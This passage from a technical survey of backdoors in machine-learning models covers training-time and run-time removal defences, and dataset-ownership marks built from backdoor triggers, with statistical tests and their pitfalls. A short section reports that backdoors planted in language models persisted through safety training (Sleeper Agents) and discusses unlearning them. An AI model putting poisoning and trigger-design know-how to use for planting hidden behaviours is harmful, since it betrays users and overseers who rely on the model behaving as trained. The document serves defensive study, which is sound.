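Results also depended heavily on the attack. Blended and SSBA were the hardest to remove, even with FT-SAM, while SAU was less consistent against SSBA and WaNet. Surprisingly, results for BadNets, the attack researchers have studied longest, varied widely with most methods. Varying the poisoning ratio between 1% and 10% made little difference to most methods, but attack success rates after FT-SAM changed markedly at lower ratios.

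Attackers adopted input-specific triggers to defeat trigger reconstruction, but these triggers were generally easier to remove than fixed ones. This may be partly because, as Xu and colleagues found, barely visible triggers can leave clearer traces inside the network.

Pruning worked better than fine-tuning with only two clean images per class, or 20 in all on CIFAR-10. Adversarial neuron pruning preserved clean accuracy but removed backdoors less reliably with fewer images. FT-SAM and neural attention distillation lost much more clean accuracy, which Dunnett and colleagues attribute to overfitting the few images. SAU lost less clean accuracy than those two.

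These results are a baseline for repairing image classifiers that have already been trained. The benchmark didn't include Narcissus or Grond, and its lowest poisoning ratio, 1%, is 25 times the rate at which Yang and colleagues planted a working backdoor. It also left out defenses that act during training or while the model is in use. Newer defenses of those kinds have produced better figures, but they were tested against different competing defenses, so their results don't overturn the benchmark's ranking.

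### Preventing the backdoor during training

A developer who still has the poisoned dataset can try to train a clean model from it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) proposes a method for this, HARVEY, that needs no clean reference images. It relies on networks usually learning a trigger before they learn natural features. After a little training, most poisoned examples have a low loss, but so do some clean ones, and no fixed cut-off separates the two groups.

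Some earlier methods train a model to recognise clean examples. HARVEY instead trains a model that is as thoroughly backdoored as possible and uses it to recognise poisoned ones. It scores each example with the reverse cross-entropy,

L = C(1 − p)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the example's label and *C* is a constant. This loss cannot exceed *C*, so its halfway point is a natural threshold. An example is suspicious if the backdoored model gives its label a probability above one half.

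The procedure has four stages:

1. Train a model on all the data for 20 passes and mark the half with the lowest loss as suspicious.
2. Train a new model on the suspicious examples, and raise its loss on the others so that it forgets them. Split the whole dataset again at the threshold. Use the lowest-loss half of the suspicious part, topped up so that no class disappears, for the next of 20 rounds.
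3. By this point the model also gives a low loss to most clean images of the target class. Recheck the suspicious examples with the model from the first round, which is less biased, and return those with a high loss to the clean set.
4. Train the final model on the clean set.

Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, except in the label-consistent attack, where they poisoned half of the target class. They compared HARVEY with four other training-time defences on ResNet-18, a standard network. ABL unlearns examples that the network fits suspiciously fast, CBD suppresses the backdoor as the model trains, and DBD and D-ST split the data in fixed proportions. The table gives the attack success rate of the final model.

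| Attack | No defence | ABL | CBD | DBD | D-ST | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Blended | 100% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 99.9% | 55.5% | 0.6% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| IAB | 100% | 6.3% | 69.1% | 83.2% | 22.0% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 99.9% | 55.8% | 32.7% | 15.3% | 99.7% | 1.2% |

Clean accuracy with HARVEY was 93.1% to 93.6% under these attacks, compared with 93.4% to 94.3% without a defence. IAB and WaNet normally require control of training, but here the researchers prepared the triggers in advance and altered only the data. On Tiny-ImageNet, HARVEY kept the success rate of every attack below 0.5%.

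HARVEY achieves this by discarding a lot of clean data. In the BadNets test, it removed all 5,000 poisoned images along with about 4,000 clean ones. This did little harm to CIFAR-10 accuracy, but it could matter more for a small dataset. When the data contained no poison, accuracy was 93.8% with HARVEY and 93.9% without it, so a developer can use HARVEY without first confirming that there is a backdoor. HARVEY increased training time from 31 minutes to 57.

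An attacker who knows about HARVEY could fill part of the dataset with copies of one clean image. The network learns these quickly too, which might lead HARVEY to collect clean examples instead of poisoned ones. When Zhao and Wressnegger tried this, the attack success rate stayed at or below 2.6%, but clean accuracy fell to between 88.1% and 92.3%, partly because the copies had replaced useful images.

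All six attacks in the HARVEY experiments give the network something it can learn easily. The experiments did not include Sleeper Agent, whose training images contain neither a trigger nor a false label, and such images may be harder for HARVEY to find.

### Correcting answers at run time

Sometimes a model is already in use and its operator can't retrain it. A detector such as STRIP can reject suspicious inputs, but a self-driving car still needs to know what the sign says. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, correct the network's internal features instead. Their method, FIRE, assumes that a trigger moves the features of different images in roughly the same direction. If *h(x)* is the list of features at some layer and *b* is the average shift that the trigger causes there, the corrected features are

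h′ = h(x) − b

and the rest of the network continues from *h′*.

To test that assumption, they first measured *b* directly on 100 images with and without a known trigger. They tried seven attacks on each of three combinations of network and dataset. In more than half of these 21 cases, subtracting *b* at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy.

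The best layer to correct depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10, correcting WaNet at the third of five layers gave 89.7% accuracy, but correcting it at either of the first two gave less than 14%. Correcting IAB worked well only at the last layer, where accuracy reached 88.1%. Although IAB makes a different trigger for each image, the network had apparently converted those triggers into a similar internal shift.

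The operator of a deployed model doesn't know the trigger, so FIRE estimates *b* from inputs that a separate detector has flagged. It averages two estimates: the difference between the flagged inputs' features and those of 100 clean images, and the difference between the flagged inputs and blurred, recoloured copies of them. The second estimate helps because blurring and recolouring tend to damage a trigger more than the object in the picture. FIRE tries the layers in order, returns the first answer that differs from the original one, and refines *b* with every flagged input.

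The table shows accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images, using a variant of ResNet-18. ZIP, the comparison method, cleans each input with an image-generating model.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | No defence | ZIP | FIRE, 1st triggered input | FIRE, 10th triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.9% | 5.3% | 27.2% | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| Blended | 93.6% | 0.2% | 45.0% | 25.4% | 64.0% |
| IAB | 91.3% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 24.6% | 72.1% |
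| WaNet | 91.2% | 3.9% | 33.6% | 17.6% | 71.4% |

By the tenth input, FIRE did better than ZIP in all 21 cases. It took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took about 1.4 seconds or more. An even simpler method, which shrinks the image and pads the edges, took about 3 milliseconds and sometimes did better than FIRE.

FIRE's weakness on the first triggered input is a serious problem for the driving example that Ahlers and colleagues use to motivate the method, because a car may encounter only one triggered sign. On traffic signs, FIRE's accuracy on the first triggered input was 76.5% for BadNets but only 20.3% for WaNet. More inputs didn't always help. For IAB, accuracy fell from 71.2% on the first input to 61.9% on the tenth.

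FIRE also depends on an accurate detector. When a fifth of the flagged CIFAR-10 inputs were clean, average accuracy on the tenth input fell from 72.8% to 68.5%. A false alarm can also do direct harm, because FIRE looks for a different answer even when the original was correct.

### Removal from language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors they had planted in language models persisted through standard safety training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reported that training a model to drop one backdoor can suppress several at once, a more hopeful result for a defender who knows one trigger but suspects others.

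The study measures how removing each backdoor shifts the model's internal activations. The more similar the shifts for two backdoors, the more removing one also weakens the other. However, all the triggers used the same template to make the comparison fair, so the model may have partly learned to ignore the template, which an attacker would have no reason to use. The study leaves backdoors with more complex mechanisms to future work.

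### Removal without detection

Every method so far relies on some sign that sets the backdoor apart, such as idle neurons, fast learning or a common shift in the features. A cryptographic backdoor may leave no sign that a defender can feasibly find. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove even such a backdoor without finding out whether it is there.

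The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The *u* cancels out, and the program never receives *x* and *y* together. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

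A suspect model's repaired answers are guaranteed to be nearly the same as those from a "canonical" source, which depends on the true data but not on the model. Some answers may still be wrong, but whoever planted the backdoor has almost no influence over which ones. The defender only needs to query the model, and can check beforehand that it is accurate on average. The guarantee also assumes that the true relationship between inputs and labels has a suitable mathematical form and that the attacker doesn't control it.

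One result covers functions of *n* yes-or-no inputs where every combination of inputs is equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an even or odd number of some chosen inputs are "yes". If every non-zero weight is large enough, an accurate model must reflect all the parities with non-zero weights, even if it has a backdoor. The defender can query the model to find these parities, then estimate their weights from trusted examples to build a complete clean model. This method works for decision trees of depth log *n*, for example, and is much faster than the best known way of learning them from examples alone.

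Another result covers numerical labels that are close to a linear function of *n* inputs, with the inputs spread evenly over a convex region. The defender repairs the model's answers one at a time. For an input *x\**, the defender picks two random points on a line through *x\**, queries the model at both, and uses a linear fit to the two answers to predict the value at *x\**. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the region, so a planter gains nothing by corrupting the model at *x\** and everywhere near it. The defender repeats the process and takes the median of the predictions.

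The number of queries doesn't grow with *n*, and the defender needs no new labelled data, whereas relearning the function would take at least on the order of *n* examples. However, the method loses precision. To guarantee an answer within δ of the canonical one, the basic version needs a model accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs, or δ/2,000 when *n* = 100. If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, a refined version reduces this loss somewhat and prevents the planter from pushing the average answer up or down.

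The same approach extends to polynomials of degree *d*, using *d* + 1 points on the line, but errors can grow by a factor of roughly (*nd*²)^*d*. For a quadratic function of 100 inputs, that factor is about 160,000, ignoring constants. The theorems also don't apply to the image classifiers in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark, because photographs are far from evenly spread over all possible combinations of pixels.

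## How does a dataset owner use a backdoor to prove that data was used?

The owner must show statistically that a suspect model outputs the target label on triggered inputs more often than an independent model would. Researchers first used backdoors this way to protect trained models and extended the idea to datasets in 2020.

### From marking models to marking datasets

A company that sells a trained model may want to recognise unauthorised copies. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) wrote a mark into a model's parameters by adding a term to the training loss. The owner needs the parameters to read this mark, but someone who offers a copied model as an online service doesn't reveal them.

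An owner can test a model for a backdoor just by querying it. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) assigned a random class, such as "automobile", to each of 100 abstract images and trained a CIFAR-10 model on them along with the ordinary data. The marked model gave the assigned class for all 100 images. An unmarked model did so for 7, close to the 10 expected by chance. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.8% with the mark and 93.4% without it.

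Each trigger in that scheme is a whole image whose label the model memorises. In the same year, a team at IBM marked models by adding triggers to ordinary training images (*Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018). According to *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020), the triggers included noise and meaningful content, such as a piece of text.

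Both schemes assume that whoever plants the mark also trains the model. Adi and colleagues, for example, tried including two, four and eight of their abstract images in every training step, and chose two. If the model doesn't learn the mark, its owner can train it again. A dataset owner has one chance to add the mark, before release, and must rely on a stranger's training run to implant it in the model. An abstract image labelled "automobile" would also look out of place in a collection of photographs.

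*Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* applied the idea to datasets in 2020, using BadNets and Blended triggers as marks. Its test found the mark in all 100 repetitions for every combination of dataset, network and trigger, even for a traffic-sign model on which the mark success rate was only 74%. However, every model had been trained on marked data, so the results don't show how often the test would wrongly flag a model trained without it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) also tested such models in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, and described the protocol in more detail.

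### The protocol

1. Choose a secret trigger and a target label.
2. Mark a small share of the examples, in the simplest case by dirty-label poisoning.
3. Release the dataset, but keep the trigger and the target secret.
4. When a suspect model appears, collect test images that don't belong to the target class. Query the model with each image twice, once clean and once with the trigger.
5. Use a statistical test to decide whether the trigger makes the target label more likely by more than a margin chosen in advance.

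*Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) reduces the protocol to two procedures, Embed and Verify. Verify uses only the suspect model, the trigger and the target label, so a positive result doesn't establish who chose the trigger or when, which makes forgery possible. In their scheme for watermarking models, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the trigger images and their labels before any dispute. This fixes the images and labels without revealing them. A dataset owner could publish a similar commitment before releasing the data.

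### The test on probabilities

Some suspect models return a probability for every class. Let *P_b* be the probability of the target label on a clean image and *P_w* the probability on the same image with the trigger. Li and colleagues test

H₀: P_w = P_b + τ

H₁: P_w > P_b + τ

The null hypothesis, H₀, is the position that the owner has to refute. In practice it also covers any rise smaller than τ.

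The trigger must raise the probability of the target label by more than a margin τ. The test needs this margin because almost any visible patch changes a model's output a little, and with enough queries even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. Li and colleagues set τ to 0.2, so the average rise must exceed 20 percentage points.

The test statistic for a paired t-test is

T = (D − τ) / (s / √m)

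where *D* is the average rise over *m* pairs of images and *s* is the standard deviation of the rises. Pairing makes each image its own control, so a bird that already looks a little like an airplane doesn't distort the result.

The p-value is the probability of getting a *T* at least this large if the true average rise were only τ. Li and colleagues reject H₀ when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the developer is innocent, which also depends on other evidence.

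Suppose the average rise over 100 pairs is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.40. With a margin of 0.2, *T* is 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.007, so the owner rejects H₀. Raising the margin to 0.25 lowers *T* to 1.25 and raises the p-value to about 0.11, which is too high to reject H₀. An owner who chose the margin after seeing the answers could therefore pick one that gives the result they want.

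Li and colleagues also derived how high the mark success rate *W* must be for the test to succeed:

√(m − 1) · (W − β − τ) > c · √(W(1 − W))

Here β is an upper limit on the target label's probability for the clean images, and *c* is the cut-off for *T*, about 1.66 for 100 pairs at the 5% level. If β is 0.05 and τ is 0.2, a success rate of about 33% is enough with 100 pairs, and about 27% is enough with 1,000. More queries can't lower the required rate below β + τ, which is 25% in this example.

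Li and colleagues marked 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and in a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The marks succeeded at least 94% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 83% on the ImageNet subset, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. Even the weakest mark raised the target label's probability by 0.72 on average, with a p-value of about 10⁻²³. On independent models, the rise was close to zero and the p-value was 1. Querying marked models with a different trigger gave the same negative result, so the models had learned the particular trigger used to mark the data.

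The method also worked on text and on graphs (data made of nodes and links), with mark success rates above 99%. Accuracy fell more on one graph dataset from Reddit, from 51.6% to 45.0% in the worst case. Twenty pairs were enough for p-values of 10⁻¹² or less on every dataset. Li and colleagues warn that more queries cost more and may make the model's operator suspicious.

### The test on labels alone

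If the suspect returns only its chosen class, *C*, the hypotheses for a triggered image *X′* and target label *t* become

H₀: C(X′) ≠ t

H₁: C(X′) = t

Li and colleagues apply a Wilcoxon test to the class numbers, such as 0 for airplane and 9 for truck. The test ranks numbers by size, although the order of the classes has no meaning. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a target class near the middle of the list, because the test may otherwise fail to detect a weak mark. To make the results more stable, they took the CIFAR-10 test images from only two classes.

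The test still detected every marked model and flagged no independent ones. Its evidence was weaker than that of the test on probabilities, with p-values of up to 0.018 on ImageNet.

### A worked example

A simpler approach with labels is to count the target answers. Suppose the owner sends 100 triggered images to a ten-class model and gets the target label for 30 of them. If an independent model would give that label with probability *q* on each image, the chance of 30 or more target answers is the binomial tail

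P(X ≥ 30) = Σₖ₌₃₀¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where *C*(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 100. If an independent model picks each of the ten classes equally often, *q* is 0.1 and the tail is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 41 million. The result looks conclusive even though the trigger failed on 70 images.

Now suppose the owner tests the same trigger on independent models and finds that they give the target label 25% of the time. With *q* = 0.25, the tail is 0.15, so about one independent model in seven would give the target label at least as often as the suspect, and the owner no longer has good evidence that the data was used.

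At the 5% level, the owner needs at least 16 target answers if the base rate is 10%, or 33 if it is 25%. An owner who wrongly assumed a 10% base rate would use the lower cut-off and accuse about 99% of independent models whose true rate was 25%.

The owner should measure the base rate on independent models, using the actual trigger. One model isn't enough, because two networks trained on different data may react differently to the same pattern. Sending more images to the suspect model measures its own reaction more precisely but doesn't show how much independent models vary. Even a p-value of 10⁻¹³², which Li and colleagues report for one CIFAR-10 model, shows only that this model reacts to the trigger by more than the margin. To infer that it trained on the owner's data, the owner also needs to know how independent models react.

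### Marks with correct labels

Marking 10% of CIFAR-10 with false labels creates 5,000 visible mistakes. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) conclude in *SoK: Dataset Copyright Auditing in Machine Learning Systems* that such dirty-label marks are often the most effective, but that the false labels make them easier to find and remove.

*Did You Train on My Dataset?* adapted clean-label poisoning to mark dataset ownership in 2023. The owner prepares the images as in the label-consistent attack, using a previously trained network to weaken their natural features. The paper extends this to text by replacing or inserting a few words. One text trigger is a change of tense to phrases that begin "will have been".

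The paper gives marking rates as shares of the target class. The table adds the share of the whole dataset and shows the results for a coloured patch. Each test used 200 images and a margin of 0.1, and the researchers repeated it 100 times.

| Dataset | Share of target class marked | Share of whole dataset | Mark success rate | Mark detected | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
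| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.1% | 46.9% | 97.6% | under 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1% | 88.3% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 0.005% | 11.8% | 0% | under 0.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 0.05% | 52.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The test never flagged a model trained on clean data. Text was easier to mark than images. Inserting one word into 1% of one class of film reviews gave a mark success rate of 99.9%. Two general filters for unusual examples found at most 3.4% of the marked images, but neither was designed to detect backdoors.

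These results come from models with the same architecture as the network used to prepare the marks. When the researchers prepared CIFAR-10 marks on a ResNet and trained a VGG network on them, the mark success rate fell from 88.3% to 34.2%, and the test found the mark in 65.5% of cases. For an Inception network, the figures were 28.5% and 58.0%. As with Sleeper Agent, the lower figures are more relevant to an owner. Marks on text transferred much better, and the test found them every time, although the three language models were closely related.

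### A different mark for each image

If every marked image carries the same patch, anyone searching the data has a single repeated pattern to find. Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *SSCL-BW*, instead train a generator, a network that makes a different faint change to each image. They train it to minimise

L = L_target + L_other + 10 · L_visible

The first term is low when an ordinary classifier misclassifies altered images of the target class. The second is low when it assigns altered images of other classes to the target class. The third measures how different the altered images look from the originals. The owner publishes altered images of the target class with their correct labels, and keeps the generator to make triggered test queries.

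At a marking rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, the mark success rate was 97.9%, and clean accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 92.5% without a mark. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the mark success rate was 82.8%, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 62.5%. These accuracy losses are about five to six percentage points, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as not significantly reducing performance. In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, BadNets reduced accuracy by only one point, while the other clean-label methods reduced it by 5.5 to 9.6 points.

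The paper doesn't state whether the 10% is a share of the whole dataset or of the target class. If it is a share of the whole dataset, every CIFAR-10 image in the target class carries a mark. That alone could reduce accuracy, as it did when Turner and colleagues poisoned a whole class.

Chest X-rays pose a further problem because they are grey, look much alike and often measure more than 2,000 by 2,500 pixels. Developers shrink them before training, which can erase a fine pattern. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) guides the generator's changes towards the parts of the scan that matter most to a classifier, and adds a loss term that discourages the fine detail that shrinking would remove.

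On CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, X-Mark had a mark success rate of 100% at marking rates of both 10% and 1%, with "No Finding" as the target label. WaNet, whose slight warping was lost when the images were shrunk, reached only 16.8% at the 10% rate. X-Mark kept working on images reduced to 128 pixels across but weakened at 64 and 32. Clean accuracy was 84.9% with the mark and 81.9% without it. There is no obvious reason for a mark to improve a classifier, so this gap may reflect chance differences between training runs.

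However, X-Mark's trigger also affected independent models. On 100 scans, it raised their probability of "No Finding" by an average of 0.26, just above the test's margin of 0.25. The p-value was 0.41, so the result did not support an accusation. With the margin of 0.2 that Li and colleagues used, the same figures would give a p-value of about 0.02 and lead to a false accusation. SSCL-BW came closer to a false accusation on these scans, with an average rise of 0.29 and a p-value of 0.058. About ten more queries with the same average and spread would have brought that p-value below 0.05.

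The abstract of *X-Mark* reports a 12% lower probability of false positives than SSCL-BW. That figure matches the drop in the average rise from 0.29 to 0.26, but the average rise is not a false-positive rate.

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the marks resemble features that classifiers learn from X-rays anyway, and attribute the high success rates at very low marking rates to classifiers' sensitivity to such features. The way the marks are made encourages this resemblance, as with Narcissus triggers. Some of X-Mark's 100% success rate may therefore come from the trigger itself.

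## How much of the training data must carry the owner's mark?

A dataset owner chooses how many examples to mark but can't control how many of them end up in a model's training data. Whoever trains the model may use only part of the dataset, mix it with a much larger collection, or both. An attacker who poisons public data faces the same uncertainty, but can post more poisoned files and can succeed with any victim who trains on them. An owner can mark only their own data, and the mark has to work in the specific model they suspect.

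Suppose the owner marks a share ρ of *n* examples, and the developer takes a random fraction *f* of the dataset and adds *m* other examples. The training data then contains ρ*fn* marked examples, and

data coverage = ρfn / (fn + m)

Taking a random part of the dataset lowers the number of marked examples but not their share. Mixing in other data lowers the share but not the number. For CIFAR-10 with a 1% mark:

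| Training data | Marked images | Data coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 500 | 1% |
| A random tenth of it | 50 | 1% |
| The whole dataset and 450,000 other images | 500 | 0.1% |
| A random tenth of it and 45,000 other images | 50 | 0.1% |

When Souly and colleagues poisoned language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. If the same holds for an owner's trigger, diluting the marked examples tenfold with unmarked data weakens the watermark much less than removing nine tenths of them.

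The developer may not select examples at random, either. In an ordinary backdoor mark, every marked example has the target label, so a developer who doesn't need that class unknowingly discards the whole mark.

### DIP: marks tied to several outputs

*Unshaken by Weak Embedding* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DIP, a backdoor mark for contributors who sell data through a broker and suspect that the broker resells it without paying them. The contributor marks at most 1% of the examples, few enough to pass for labelling errors.

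Like Yang and colleagues' attack, DIP marks the most central image in each cluster of similar images, using 500 clusters on CIFAR-10. Choosing images this way raised the mark success rate only slightly compared with random selection, but it brought the proportions of the model's answers closer to the planned ones.

Those proportions are part of the mark. In the version for models that return only a label, the owner gives 20% of the marked images one false label and the other 80% a different one. The owner then sends the suspect model 100 triggered images and runs two tests. The label test checks whether the model returns those false labels, and the proportion test checks whether they are split roughly 20 to 80. DIP reports a match if either test's p-value is below 0.05.

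The version for models that return probabilities uses a single target label. For each relabelled image, the owner adds three copies with the trigger and the correct label. The model learns to rank the correct class first and give the target a probability of around 25%, so the trigger seldom changes the predicted class. However, 500 relabelled images require 1,500 such copies, so nearly 4% of the CIFAR-10 images carry the trigger.

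DIP's average mark success rate is 89.4% at a 1% marking rate. This matches the mean of four averages: 88.3% and 94.6% for the two versions on images, and 90.3% and 84.2% on text generation. Individual results vary far more. On CIFAR-10, the label version succeeded 99.6% of the time with a white patch, but only 22.3% of the time with a trigger that warps each image differently, and neither test detected that mark. Wang and colleagues say that 1% of the images is too few for the model to learn such a subtle pattern, which is consistent with the attacker's budget curve, where fainter triggers also need more marked examples.

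When the verifier saw only the model's predicted labels, DIP could detect its mark with as little as 0.4% of the training data marked, or 200 CIFAR-10 images, while the older marks in the comparison failed at every rate up to 1%. Part of this advantage comes from the label test, which can miss a strong mark. In a related experiment at 1%, where training included rotated, cropped or brightened images, the test failed to detect an ordinary single-target backdoor that still succeeded on at least 93% of triggered images. A simple count of target labels would have detected it, because if an independent model gives the target label 10% of the time, the chance of 93 or more such answers in 100 is below 10⁻⁸⁰.

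The proportion test is also less specific than it seems. It compares the planned and observed proportions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. A model that always chose the 80% class would score

0.8 / √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.97

which is above the average of 0.92 that DIP achieved on images. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model learned the split. Accepting the smaller of two p-values can also nearly double the false-accusation rate, from 5% to almost 10%, although DIP flagged none of the independent models in the experiments.

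The 1% in these experiments is a share of the whole training set, and DIP selected the images from that whole set. A contributor who supplied a tenth of the data would have to mark 10% of their own files to reach the same coverage, and could choose only from those files.

### Dilution in code and text

*PuzzleMark* marks code by renaming variables. If a function contains the names "key" and "iterator", the owner renames some other variable "key_iterator". A code-completion model trained on enough of these functions learns to join the two names. To test for this, the owner replaces "iterator" with "unknown_token" and checks whether the model writes "key_unknown_token", which a model not trained on the marked code is unlikely to do. The pair of names is the backdoor's trigger, and the joined name is its target. A universal version uses the function's first variable name instead of a fixed word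 such as "key".

The Python dataset has 412,178 functions, so a 1% mark covers about 4,100 of them. Diluting the marked share to 0.1% would take 3.69 million extra samples, which a developer may struggle to find. At 0.1%, five of the six marks tested on Python and Java still gave p-values below 10⁻³⁶. The universal mark for Python failed at that rate. Its p-value rose from about 10⁻⁷² at 1% to 10⁻⁶ at 0.2% and 1 at 0.1%.

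However, *PuzzleMark* simulated dilution by marking fewer functions instead of adding clean ones. The 0.1% test on Python had only about 410 marked functions, whereas adding clean code would have left all 4,100 in place. If the number of marked examples matters most, the simulation was harsher than real dilution. But it didn't test how training on ten times as much code would affect the mark.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, did add clean data. The owner secretly picks 250 random pairs of fairly common words, such as "primarily" and "occurs". A language model then edits the dataset, without changing its meaning, so that the two words of a pair appear in the same example more often. A model trained on the edited text should also use the paired words together more often. This mark is not a backdoor, because it has no trigger and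 no target output.

To test a suspect model, the owner has it write 20,000 quiz questions and measures how strongly the words in each possible pair go together, compared with the original dataset. If *K* of all *N* possible pairs show a rise above a fixed threshold, and *X* of them are among the *d* secret pairs, the p-value is

p = Pr(Z ≥ X)

where *Z* is the number of raised pairs in a random draw of *d* pairs from the *N*. For example, if 10% of all pairs are above the threshold, about 25 of the 250 secret pairs should be too. Finding 40 would give a p-value of about 0.002.

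If a model was not trained on the marked data, its outputs don't depend on which pairs the owner drew, so the chance of a p-value below 0.05 is at most 5%, whatever the model's design or training. The owner can establish this without independent models, which a backdoor trigger would require.

Huang and colleagues marked 1,000 science questions and fine-tuned four models on them, alone or mixed with 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 abstracts of scientific papers. The table gives the median p-value over five sets of secret pairs. The percentages are shares of the fine-tuning tokens.

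| Model | Marked questions only | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

At a marked share of 3.3%, all four medians are below 0.05. At 0.7%, only the medians for the two larger models are, one of them barely. The number of marked questions stayed the same, so the share mattered here. This is probably because clean text often contains the common words in the secret pairs, whereas it almost never contains a backdoor's trigger. Training on clean text therefore pulls the model back towards using those words normally.

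The added abstracts may have been a mild form of dilution, because the test asks the model for quiz questions, and mixing in other quiz questions could weaken the mark more. Huang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. They left pretraining, where the marked share would usually be much smaller, for future work.

### One contributor among many

*PuzzleMark* also tested marking only one software project in the Python dataset, using three projects in turn. These had about 100, 400 and 1,000 functions that could be marked, or roughly 0.02%, 0.1% and 0.24% of the dataset. All three marks worked for the two larger projects, with p-values of 10⁻¹⁴ or less. For the smallest project, two marks failed and the third had a p-value of 0.029. This is weak evidence, because three independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low by chance about 8% of the time.

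The universal mark failed when about 410 marked functions came from across the dataset, but it worked when about 400 came from a single project. Functions from one project tend to resemble each other, so the same number of marks may represent them better. If so, a small contributor with very uniform data needs less coverage than one with varied data.

SLIM, the mark made of reworded openings with different continuations, is designed for people who contribute even less of the training data. Wu and Cao treat low coverage as a separate requirement, which they say earlier work largely overlooked. The owner picks a passage that a language model scores as unusual and splits it about a fifth of the way through. Another language model then writes the versions of the passage.

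The instability arises because a language model represents similar openings with similar internal features, so training on the versions teaches it many different continuations for nearly the same representation. SLIM is at most a borderline backdoor because, although the opening works somewhat like a trigger, the owner looks for instability rather than a chosen output.

To measure the instability, the owner has the suspect model continue the original opening 60 times and compares the first three words of every pair of continuations. The owner then repeats this with the last three words of the opening removed, which moves the starting point outside the unstable region. A *t*-statistic measures how much less alike the continuations of the full opening are than those of the shortened one. Each continuation appears in 59 of the 1,770 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the usual p-value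 would be misleading. Wu and Cao therefore use the statistic as a score and set the cut-off by experiment.

In the tests on 500,000 abstracts, 16 versions of a passage lowered the score by more than 40 compared with the same model before this training, while the scores of unmarked passages hardly moved. The tests without that earlier model used 64 versions, or about 0.013% of the collection, and compared the scores with those of 60 unmarked passages. All three marked passages stood out clearly. This is encouraging, but with only three passages tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level.

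The signal weakened gradually as the collection grew from 200,000 to 500,000 abstracts. It was undetectable in a model with 1 billion parameters, clear in one with 4 billion and weaker in one with 9 billion. Further training on 200,000 other abstracts also weakened it. When that training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, the three scores went from between 90 and 153 below the baseline to between 46 and 52 below it, close to the cut-off of 40. Wu and Cao suggest adding more versions for larger collections and models.

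Adding 16 versions of one passage may be impractical for the people SLIM is meant to help. Someone who contributed ten emails would have to add more versions than they have emails. And if a developer takes a random tenth of the collection, that sample will include only one or two of the 16 versions on average.

### Voices and tasks the owner cannot foresee

Even if the developer uses all the marked data, the mark may not affect the model's behavior on the inputs that matter in the test. In speaker verification, the system compares a recording with a voiceprint, the average feature vector of an enrolled person's recordings, and accepts the recording if the two are close enough. CBW gives each group of similar speakers its own trigger so that at least one trigger is likely to lie near any voice enrolled later.

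In the main experiments, Li and colleagues used 20 groups and marked 15% of the recordings, so each trigger appeared in about 0.75% of the data on average. The triggers were quiet tones of different frequencies. To test ownership, the owner plays all 20 tones, and the attempt succeeds if the system accepts any of them.

Li and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance of success, *q*, for one enrolled person:

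q ≥ Cov(R − δ)

Here *R* is the greatest distance from a voiceprint at which the system accepts a recording. Each trigger has an anchor, the point in feature space where the owner hopes the model will map it, and δ is the largest distance between any trigger and its anchor. Cov(*r*) is the probability that a new voiceprint lies within *r* of at least one anchor. For the proof, suppose a voiceprint is within *R* − δ of an anchor. That anchor's trigger is within δ of the anchor, so by the triangle inequality it is at most *R* from the voiceprint, and the system accepts it.

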